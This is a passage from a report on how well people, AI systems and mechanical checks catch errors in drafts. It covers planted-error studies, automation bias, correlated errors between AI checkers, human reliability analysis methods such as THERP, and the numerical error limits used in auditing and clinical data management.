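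Planting known errors is another way to measure what reviewers miss. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and a checker based on GPT-5 found 60% of them. They also used the checker to search 2,500 published AI research papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper, and when human experts examined 316 of its findings, 83.2% were real. These figures suggest about 6.5 real mistakes per published paper, most of them minor, if the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones.

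Planting errors can also reveal which ones every reviewer misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, which Litvak knew about only because he had deleted the information himself.

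## How well can people and AI systems check AI-written drafts?

Most measured detection rates come from text that people wrote, and AI drafts contain a different mix of errors. Language models rarely make spelling mistakes, the kind proofreaders find most easily. Their errors are mostly wrong facts, unsupported claims and omissions. The 39% of meaning errors that Shafto's participants corrected is therefore a better guide to detection rates in AI drafts than the 85% to 95% of misspellings that proofreaders find.

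Few experiments have had professionals review AI text with known errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* includes a very small one, in which six physicians wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The drafts also omitted six items, which the physicians left out 58% of the time when they wrote notes without AI. The omissions may have been unimportant, but the 58% rate also suggests that many reviewers wouldn't have noticed them.

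In *RadMatch (2026)*, radiologists found most of the errors planted in reports. They marked an average of 2.7 errors in reports with three or four planted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. If everything they marked was a planted error, they found 60% to 84% of the errors in the second group. They raised only three false alarms in 32 readings of unaltered reports. However, they were only looking for errors, whereas a doctor signing a note is usually also treating patients.

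Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted 26 errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They told 12 experienced teachers that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its ratings. If one planted error and one correct rating were picked at random, a teacher would agree more with the correct one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When errors are rare

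People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Adding reviewers may not prevent missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI (2026)* explains that people who see the same low rate of targets can develop the same bias towards answering "no", so their misses become correlated.

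If the effect applies to reading, better AI drafts will make reviewers less effective. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, so a 200-item draft has two errors instead of ten. A reviewer who still finds 80% of errors leaves 0.4 on average, down from 2. If the detection rate falls to 50%, one error remains on average, so the final document has half as many errors as before, although the draft had a fifth as many. The better draft still helps, because even without review it would have only two errors, the same number the earlier draft has after review.

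Experiments with planted errors may overestimate detection rates in ordinary use, because the test documents usually contain many more errors than a good draft. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is for long AI-written documents.

### When reviewers defer to AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, and the other received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

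The physicians scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the wrong advice lowered first-choice accuracy in those cases by about 29 percentage points.

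Deference may explain only part of that drop. The trial had no group without AI, and physicians who received wrong advice also didn't get the correct advice that helped the other group. A physician who ignored every wrong recommendation could still have scored below 84.9%.

Stronger evidence comes from a mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Unless inexperienced radiologists misjudge about four out of five mammograms when working alone, the wrong ratings made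 their judgments worse rather than merely failing to help.

The review adds that fluent, confident AI text could make deference worse, but that the studies it covers did not test this directly.

### Recommendations with citations

Reviewers may defer less to a recommendation if they can quickly check the evidence for it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on debt collection cases in Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. The county's Superior Court handles up to 30,000 requests for default judgments from debt collectors each year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

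Worledge and colleagues first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant, based on GPT-4.1, that checks each file against seven legal requirements. The model selects relevant quotes and tables, and a program confirms that they appear in the file. The model then recommends whether to accept each requirement as satisfied, with links to the evidence. Sixty-six law students reviewed 168 test cases, some with the assistant and some without. The researchers compared 204 reviews from each group.

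The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and reduced the time per requirement by 25.9%. It helped most when students had to search many pages for a fact. They made 62% fewer errors on the balance at the time the original lender wrote off the debt, 48% fewer on the debtor's address, and 47% fewer on the date of the last payment. They made only 5% fewer errors when checking whether the request matched the original complaint.

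Most of this improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that students without the assistant raised about 140 false alarms and missed 22 of 89 defects, while those with it raised about 75 and missed 14. The detection rate therefore rose from 75% to 84%, a smaller gain than the 62% figure might suggest. The gain is also uncertain because some of the differences between the groups come from only one or two cases.

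Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some mistakes on points that unassisted students had judged correctly. Students using the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Time and a checklist may help reviewers catch defects more than an AI assistant does. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented judgment. Students without the assistant had up to ten minutes per case and a list of requirements, and they rejected 73% of cases with such defects. The assistant raised this to 82%. But the unassisted students also wrongly found such a defect in 18% of the cases that had none, so part of their advantage over the court came from being stricter.

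### AI systems as reviewers

An AI system can also review a document by itself. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents containing 4,123 planted errors. Finance experts first wrote examples of 15 types of error, and GPT-4o then inserted similar errors into sections of each document. Sometimes the researchers first joined distant paragraphs so that GPT-4o could create contradictions between them. GPT-4o filtered out unsuitable errors, and five experts checked the rest.

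The table compares GPT-4o, the best model in the main test, with two second-year finance students who reviewed a sample of 100 documents. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, so at 40% precision, six in ten reported errors are false alarms.

| Type of error | GPT-4o: errors found | GPT-4o: precision | Students: errors found | Students: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as an impossible date | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
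| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Financial reasoning, such as a contradiction | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more errors than the students but raised many more false alarms. At its overall rates, it would report about seven errors in a document that contained four, and fewer than three of those reports would be correct. The scoring makes both rates look worse than they are, because a model gets no credit for finding an error if it names the wrong type. But GPT-4o also had an unusual advantage, because it wrote and filtered the errors it was later asked to find.

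Results also varied within these groups. GPT-4o found about 90% of impossible dates and wrong units, 27% of wrong legal references and 22% of calculation errors. Only 6% of the calculation errors it reported were real.

AI models were much worse at finding errors in longer documents. He et al. measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with precision and is low if either is low. The best model for each type of document scored 58% to 60% on short research reports, but 15% on prospectuses for share listings and 10% on those for bonds. These documents also differ in content, so length may not account for the whole drop. Most models also did worst on errors in the middle of a document.

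The main tests date from May 2025, so newer models probably do better. On a small set of English documents, GPT-5 found half the errors, and 57% of the errors it reported were real. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors planted in ten papers, but it made 512 comments, about seven for each planted error it found. Some of the other comments may have identified real flaws, but nobody checked. Someone who has to read about 51 comments per paper could easily dismiss an important one.

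### Why a second AI check can miss the same errors

A second check helps most when it finds errors that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

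If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.26, about 8% get past both, and at 0.36 almost 10% do. At 0.36, the second checker still finds 80% of all errors, but only about half of those the first one missed.

Those two correlations come from a study of 15 open models in which Gorbett and colleagues tested probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. The average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Mixing families barely changed how often both models' probes accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore matter more than choosing one from another company.

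The models in this study judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text another wrote. They also cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading AI judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

Other tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so the problem may persist as models improve.

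Error correlations in forecasting are higher but harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. But when an unlikely event happens, all good forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation comes from the events.

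Several AI reviewers can still find more errors than one. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, but combining the general-purpose models raised the total from 71 to 91. Unlike a majority vote, this method includes an error even if only one model reports it, so the combined list also includes every model's false alarms.

Even so, the reviewers missed some of the same errors. All 11 systems in Litvak's results missed seven out of 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500.

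### Mechanical checks and judgement

A program that follows fixed rules can check some items, such as whether a cited case exists, whether a column of figures adds up, or whether a number in the text matches the one in a table. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules. These checks are no more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, and they are unaffected by a language model's misconceptions. GPT-4o's poor results on calculation errors are a good reason to check arithmetic with a program instead.

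Other items require someone to judge whether a source supports a claim, whether a formal theorem states what the mathematician meant, or whether a report omits an important risk. In KPMG's report, for example, the sources don't support 42% of the claims with traceable references, and correcting every one of those references would not have fixed these claims.

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of check in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*. They gave six AI agents simulated tasks, such as recording whether a doctor had been told about a finding. Many of the patient files contained a misleading document, such as a letter that named the wrong side of the body. In one set-up, fixed rules checked, among other things, whether the cited sources existed and were current. In another, an AI checker also looked for problems such as contradictions and unjustified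 certainty.

| Checks before an entry was saved | Tasks with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic system checks only | 19.4% |
| Fixed rules added | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and an AI checker added | 13.2% |

The reduction from the rules alone was small enough to be due to chance. The rules did catch some errors, such as when an agent tried to record a telephone call about an earlier X-ray in the summary of a later scan. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to a different examination. But when a file contained a misleading document, 58% of the false statements cited it. The source was real, but the agent had misjudged what it showed. About two thirds of the entries that the checks blocked would not have caused an error, though blocking them didn't noticeably reduce the number of tasks the agents completed correctly.

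Judgement was also the weakest point in an experiment with AI-written social science. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared an AI system that did everything itself with one that used fixed programs for data and statistics and required human approval at three stages. With the second system, the share of studies whose text and results were inconsistent fell from 71% to 22%, but the share with an inadequate method for establishing cause and effect fell only from 69% to 35%. The second system added both the fixed programs and the human approvals, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

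A hypothetical 200-item investment report illustrates the effect of separating the two kinds of item. A program can check 140 of the items, such as totals and whether sources exist, and the other 60 require judgement. In the draft, 5% of each kind are wrong. A reviewer who reads everything finds 60% of the mechanical errors and 45% of the errors in items that require judgement, roughly the range of the finance students' results. The program finds 95% of the mechanical errors. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

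| Check | Mechanical errors left | Errors of judgement left | Residual error rate | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 5% | over 99.9% |
| Reviewer checks everything | 2.8 | 1.65 | 2.2% | 99% |
| Program checks mechanical items, reviewer checks the rest | 0.35 | 1.65 | 1.0% | 87% |
| The same, but the reviewer has more time and finds 70% | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.6% | 72% |

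The program more than halves the residual error rate, but the report still has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Errors of judgement make up 30% of the errors in the draft and over 80% of those left after the program and reviewer have checked it. Even a perfect program would only lower the chance of an error from 87% to 81%, so any large further improvement has to come from reducing errors of judgement.

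The table excludes omissions, but a list of required contents can make it possible to check for some of them mechanically. In one of his papers, Litvak deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no AI reviewer asked for it. A journal that requires this statement in a separate field could detect its absence automatically, though someone would still have to judge whether the statement was true.

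## What does human reliability analysis say about adding more checks?

Adding a second reviewer can remove more errors from a document, but the second may miss the same errors as the first. Engineers have studied this problem since the 1960s in human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at tasks in dangerous work, especially in nuclear power plants. Its basic measure is the human error probability, the number of failures at a task divided by the number of opportunities to fail.

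The most widely used method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces it to a paper that Alan Swain presented in 1962. Swain and his colleagues at Sandia Laboratories spent the rest of the 1960s collecting data on human performance, mainly to make nuclear weapons assembly more reliable. He later adapted the method to power plants, and the final version of its handbook appeared in 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island.

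### How THERP works

An analyst first breaks a job down into small steps, using written procedures, site visits and observation. The handbook's tables give a human error probability for each kind of step. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress and inexperience. *P-203*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives multipliers of up to 10 for these conditions (Boring and Gertman, 2016). The analyst also adjusts for dependence, the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely.

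Next, the analyst draws an event tree, in which every step splits into a success branch and a failure branch. A checker who catches a mistake appears as a recovery, a branch that leads from failure back to success. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that path, then adds the results for all paths that end in failure to get the chance that the job fails.

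Swain and Guttmann's 1980 draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* gives the example of a technician who calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. He has a 1% chance of setting up the equipment incorrectly. If he does, the first instrument will seem to need adjusting, and he will adjust it. When the second also seems wrong, he has a 90% chance of becoming suspicious and rechecking his equipment. If he doesn't, he will adjust the second and third as well. The chance that all three end up wrong is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If the three mistakes were independent, each with a 1% chance, the chance of all three happening would be only one in a million. Similarly, a wrong exchange rate can make many figures in a financial report wrong.

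### How often checkers fail

Swain and Guttmann's estimates for people who check somebody else's work range from 1% of errors missed to all of them.

| Kind of check | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check, such as taking a separate measurement | 1% |
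| Second routine check of the same work | 50% of what the first missed |
| Third or later routine check | Everything, for the purposes of the analysis |

Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They took the 10% chance that a checker misses an error from an earlier reactor safety study, doubled it for checks without written materials and halved it for one-off checks, when people are more alert. They also drew on their experience in weapons production and on studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worst when defects were rare or of several kinds, as errors in a good AI draft are likely to be. Even in the standard case, the 10% could be anything from 5% to 50%.

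Swain and Guttmann put a low value on later checks partly because they expected the checkers to be less motivated. In an experiment at an electronics plant, the first inspection found 45% of the defects, the next two found about 15% more each, and inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing new. The first three inspections together found about 75% of the defects, whereas three independent inspections that each caught 45% would have found 83%. Swain and Guttmann expected later checks to do worse in a power plant, because the inspectors in the experiment saw it as a challenge, while a third checker doing routine work expects to find nothing and may regard the task as "make-work".

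Swain and Guttmann thought that checks would rarely, if ever, do more harm than good, despite the objection that workers become careless if they know someone will check their work. If a checker misses 10% of errors, the worker would have to make ten times as many to cancel out the benefit.

A bigger danger is that the check doesn't happen as planned. Swain and Guttmann estimated that people fail to use a checklist properly half the time, and some reviewers of their handbook considered even that optimistic. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt and watch the meter while an assembler tightened it. Instead, he asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler watched the inspector, rather than the meter, until the inspector said that was enough. An analyst who counted this as a normal check would underestimate the chance of failure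 by a factor of ten.

### When checkers miss the same errors

THERP has five levels of dependence. Let N be the chance that the second checker misses an error when the two checks are independent. If the first checker has already missed it, the chance that the second does too is:

- N for zero dependence
- (1 + 19N)/20 for low dependence
- (1 + 6N)/7 for moderate dependence
- (1 + N)/2 for high dependence
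- 1 for complete dependence

Each result is a weighted average of N and 1, and the weight on 1 rises from zero to 5%, 14%, 50% and 100% as dependence increases. So even a second checker who would miss nothing when working independently will, at high dependence, miss half of the errors that got past the first checker.

Analysts usually have to choose the level of dependence by judgement. Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and place, or when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should choose the higher.

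They illustrate the levels with a man checking his own tax return. If he adds up a column again in the same direction, dependence is high. Adding it from the bottom up reduces dependence to low, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If he waits a day and starts afresh, his arithmetic is practically independent of the first attempt. But if he misread an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misread it again, so dependence for that kind of error is still high or complete, and the second check is unlikely to catch it.

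### Two checkers and one draft

Suppose each item in a 200-item draft has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and two checkers each miss 10% of errors and correct the rest. The unchecked draft has an 87% chance of containing an error. After one check, the chance is 18%. The benefit of the second check depends on the level of dependence between the checkers.

| Dependence between the checkers | Second checker misses, of what the first missed | Residual error rate | Chance of at least one error |
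|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 0.010% | 2.0% |
| Low | 14.5% | 0.015% | 2.9% |
| Moderate | 23% | 0.023% | 4.5% |
| High | 55% | 0.055% | 10.4% |
| Complete | 100% | 0.100% | 18.1% |

With independent checks, the residual error rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one item in 10,000, and about 2% of documents are flawed. With high dependence, the second checker misses 55% of the errors the first one missed, rather than 10%, and about 10% of documents are flawed. An organisation that assumed independence would underestimate its failure rate by a factor of five. Adding a highly dependent second checker helps about as much as instead replacing the first checker with one who misses 5% of errors rather than 10%, which would leave 9.5% of documents flawed.

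These inputs are illustrative, and a miss rate of 10% is low for people reading text. If each checker missed 40% of errors, one check would leave 55% of documents flawed. A second check would reduce this to 27% if it were independent of the first, and to 43% if dependence were high.

Skipped checks also add risk. If nobody does the second check on one document in five, the 2% figure for independent checkers with a 10% miss rate rises to about 5%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the documents that only one person checked.

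### Simpler and newer methods

A full THERP analysis takes a lot of work, so the NRC sponsored a simpler method called SPAR-H, published in 2005. It replaces THERP's long tables with two starting probabilities, 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by ratings for eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty, and work processes.

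For example, high stress doubles the probability of a wrong diagnosis, and a highly complex problem and poor procedures each multiply it by five. Together they would raise a probability of 1% to 50%. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H applies a correction that keeps the result below 100%, which here lowers the 50% to 34%.

SPAR-H keeps THERP's dependence equations but replaces some of the judgement with a worksheet. The analyst records whether the two tasks have the same crew and location, whether they are close in time, and whether the crew receives new cues in between. Dependence is complete if the same crew acts again soon afterwards in the same place, and low if a different crew acts later.

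The worksheet also sets minimum levels of dependence for a series of checkers, with at least moderate dependence for the third error in a sequence and at least high dependence for the fourth. If the drafter's mistake counts as the first error, these minimums apply to the second and third checkers. Three checkers who each miss 10% of errors would then leave at least 2.5% of the 200-item documents flawed, compared with 0.2% if they were independent.

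The NRC has since developed a family of methods called IDHEAS. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) ask analysts to explain how the first failure changes the conditions for the second task. Analysts check whether the two tasks share functions or systems, personnel, a location or a procedure, and whether they are close in time. A shared procedure makes the second failure certain if the procedure itself probably caused the first and nobody has a chance to notice the problem in between.

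In other cases, the analyst can rule out a connection by giving a reason. Having at least four times as long as the second task requires, for example, makes closeness in time negligible. Each remaining effect receives a value d for its impact, and a quick estimate of the second failure's probability is

1 − (1 − P₂)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

where P₂ is the probability without dependence. With a single effect, this is the same as THERP's weighted average, and high dependence corresponds to a d of 0.5. The advantage of the newer formula is that it records where the dependence comes from. Suppose that a second checker would normally miss 10% of errors, that an ambiguous style guide used by both checkers has an impact of 0.2, and that time pressure left over from the first check has an impact of 0.05. The second checker then misses about 32% of what the first missed. Rewriting the style guide would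 reduce this to 14.5%, but giving the checker more time would reduce it only to 28%. (The impact values here are invented.)

### Floors under very small probabilities

Multiplying several small probabilities can produce an implausibly low miss rate. If four independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, only one error in 10,000 gets past all of them, and with eight checkers only one in 100 million does. Long before the rate gets that low, the main risk becomes something the calculation leaves out, such as a fire alarm during the final review or someone publishing the wrong version of the file.

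Analysts often set a floor under the joint probability of several human failures. The NRC's step-by-step guide to SPAR-H ends with such a minimum. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice to NRC guidance that suggested a floor of about one in 100,000, because analysts can hardly rule out random events such as a heart attack. Other guidance sometimes lowers the floor to one in a million. A floor also keeps important accident scenarios in the analysis when an analyst has wrongly assumed that failures are independent.

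Presley and colleagues accept these reasons but warn against applying a floor automatically. In the original guidance, it may have been intended as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence. A floor doesn't show how to improve a plant, and it can make a sequence with five chances of recovery seem as risky as one with two. It can also count the same risk more than once. If a single heart attack would cause two different combinations of failures, giving each combination its own floor of one in 100,000 doubles the calculated risk.

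Double counting can happen with documents too. Suppose an organisation accidentally publishes the unchecked draft once in 1,000 times. If the draft has an 87% chance of containing an error, this accident puts errors in about 0.09% of documents, however good the checks are. An analyst who instead gave each error in the draft its own one-in-1,000 chance of escaping all checks would get 0.2%. A floor for such accidents should therefore apply to the whole document.

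### How strong is the evidence?

Human reliability analysis has always lacked data, partly because serious accidents in nuclear plants are rare. Swain and Guttmann said that many of their numbers rested on their own judgement and wrote, "we hope that others will verify our speculations". They were most confident in the estimates for routine operations and called applications to unusual situations highly speculative. More than four decades later, *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations.

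The dependence equations have a particularly weak basis. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, found no documented technical basis for the weights of 5%, 14% and 50%. They estimated new weights for eight pairs of actions from an experiment in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. The new weights ranged from 20% to 100%, and five were about 50% or higher, which suggests that analysts who assume low or moderate dependence may be too optimistic.

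However, the estimates are very uncertain. Each of the eight pairs of actions has only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in just one or two of them. The weights would be too high if the analysis left out pairs that never failed together. Yang and Park also took the probability of an independent failure from SPAR-H because they could not measure it in their data. They describe the analysis as preliminary.

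They found that dependence was weaker between actions in different parts of the control interface, as one would expect. But it was stronger between actions that required different kinds of thinking, contrary to a common assumption. This may be because those actions were successive parts of one task, such as diagnosing a problem and then acting on the diagnosis. If this finding holds up, giving two people different roles in a review may not be enough to make their errors independent.

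### What carries over to AI drafting

THERP's error probabilities are for trained operators following a fixed procedure, and they don't apply to AI drafters or checkers. No validated table exists for AI, and one would soon go out of date because models change every few months, much faster than those operators do.

Even among human tasks, an error rate from one kind of work can give absurd results in another. Boring and Gertman apply THERP's rate for routine repetitive tasks, 0.3% to 1%, to a pianist playing the 3,996 keystrokes in the first movement of a Mozart concerto. This predicts 12 to 40 wrong notes per performance, enough to ruin a professional's reputation. An error rate from clinical notes could be just as misleading for audit reports.

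The dependence equations are more useful because they show what to measure. If two checkers have the same miss rate, the weight in THERP's equations equals the correlation between their misses. The average correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 that Gorbett and colleagues found between AI models fall between moderate and high dependence. At those correlations, the two checkers in the example, who each miss 10%, would leave about 6% to 8% of documents flawed. Running the same model again can be worse. The repeat runs in Litvak's test found nothing new, which is complete dependence.

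Swain and Guttmann preferred direct measurement to their equations. An organisation can measure the dependence between two checkers by planting errors in a set of drafts and giving the drafts to each checker separately. Suppose it plants 100 errors. The first checker misses 20, and the second misses 25, including 12 of those 20. The second checker therefore misses 60% of the errors that get past the first, compared with 25% of all errors. Yang and Park's formula gives a weight of 47% for these counts, close to high dependence. But the 60% is based on only 20 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and a reliable estimate needs several hundred planted errors. The organisation would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the kind of document.

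The causes of dependence differ somewhat between control rooms and document review. In a control room, one failure often makes the next task harder by using up time or causing confusion. Two reviewers of a document may miss the same error even if they never communicate, because the error is hard to see or the source is ambiguous. More time or separate offices wouldn't solve that problem.

A second check is more likely to find new errors if it uses a different method or different information. A reviewer who compares an AI-written claim only with the AI's own summary of the source is like an inspector who asks the assembler for the correct torque. Opening the source takes longer, but it is the only way to notice that the summary is wrong.

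## Which professions set numerical error limits, and what do the limits count?

Some errors survive several checks, and most professions leave individuals to judge how many are acceptable. Auditors, clinical trial managers, court reporters and broadcasters have put figures in writing, but the figures measure different things. Some limit the errors in finished work, while others are pass marks in tests for the people who do the work.

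### Money misstated in company accounts

Auditors measure errors in money instead of counting them. Under *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), a standard from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a misstatement or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the financial decisions of people who use the accounts. At the start of an audit, the auditor sets this threshold as an amount, often a percentage of profit or revenue. The FRC's examples are 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of total revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organisation. Auditors may choose higher or lower percentages.

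Several misstatements can each be immaterial but exceed the limit together, and an audit won't find all of them. Auditors therefore plan their tests around a lower amount, called performance materiality. For a company with a pre-tax profit of £20 million, materiality set at 5% of that profit is £1 million. An auditor who sets performance materiality at £700,000 leaves a margin of £300,000 for undetected or uncorrected misstatements. The margin has to make the risk that total misstatements exceed materiality "appropriately low", but the FRC gives no figure for that risk and no formula for the margin.

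In the United States, *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit sampling, applies the same idea to single accounts. Tolerable misstatement is the most an account can be wrong by without making the financial statements materially wrong when combined with other misstatements. In the standard's example, it is $50,000 for a balance of $1 million. Auditors usually check only a sample and project the result to the whole account. If they check 50 of an account's 1,000 items and find overstatements totaling $3,000, the projected overstatement is $60,000, which would exceed a $50,000 limit. A projection of $10,000 would be well below the limit, but one of $45,000 might still be too high, because the sample could have missed some of the misstatement.

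The PCAOB also gives figures closer to a per-item error rate, for how often staff skip a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. An auditor who plans to rely heavily on a control without testing it in other ways might accept a rate of up to 5%. If the auditor also runs other tests, 10% or more could be reasonable. These rates can be fairly high because a payment made without approval may still be correct. If staff skipped the control more often, the auditor relies on it less and checks more of the figures directly.

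### What a small misstatement can hide

Many accountants have used a rule of thumb that a misstatement below 5% is immaterial unless something egregious is involved, such as theft by senior managers. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accepts this only as a first step. In its main example, a company has overstated its net income and earnings per share by 4%, and its managers and auditor conclude that this is immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC staff reject that reasoning because exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

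A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and that depends on what it conceals. Suppose a bank can demand repayment of a loan if a company's annual profit falls below $10 million. The company makes $9.8 million but reports $10.1 million. The overstatement is only about 3%, but it hides the bank's right to demand repayment. The SEC staff list other small misstatements that could be material, including those that turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, raise managers' bonuses or conceal an illegal transaction.

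Errors that cancel out can also be material. If a company overstates both its revenue and its expenses by $5 million, its profit is correct, but investors will think it sells more than it does. An automated check that checked only the final profit would miss both errors.

The SEC issued the bulletin because more companies were using "immaterial" adjustments to manage reported earnings. Once managers know the threshold, they can keep each misstatement just below it. The SEC staff treat intent as evidence of materiality, since managers would have little reason to misstate a figure they thought investors would ignore. Any published limit on document errors could encourage similar behaviour if the people who benefit from an error also decide how to count it.

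### Fields in clinical trial data

In clinical trials, the limits count errors in data fields, such as a patient's blood pressure or the date of a visit. Regulators set no minimum standard for data quality, so each organisation chooses its own. *Measuring Data Quality* (2024), a chapter of the Society for Clinical Data Management's practice guide, gives 50 errors per 10,000 fields as a popular overall limit. Many organisations set separate limits of 0 to 10 errors per 10,000 for critical fields, which measure a treatment's safety or effectiveness, and 20 to 100 for the rest. The chapter recommends checking every critical field; a sample is enough for the others.

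Even a strict limit allows many errors in a large trial. According to the National Academies' *Final Comments*, a typical year-long trial with 2,000 patients generates up to 3 million data points. At a limit of 50 errors per 10,000 fields, up to 15,000 of those data points could be wrong. At that rate, a single patient's record with 200 fields would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error, if errors were independent. If 20 of those fields were critical and met a limit of 10 per 10,000, the chance of an error among them would be 2%.

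As with KPMG's endnotes, the error rate also depends on what people count. In an example from *Measuring Data Quality*, two companies find the same 10 errors in a database, but one reports half the other's error rate because it also counts fields the computer fills in automatically.

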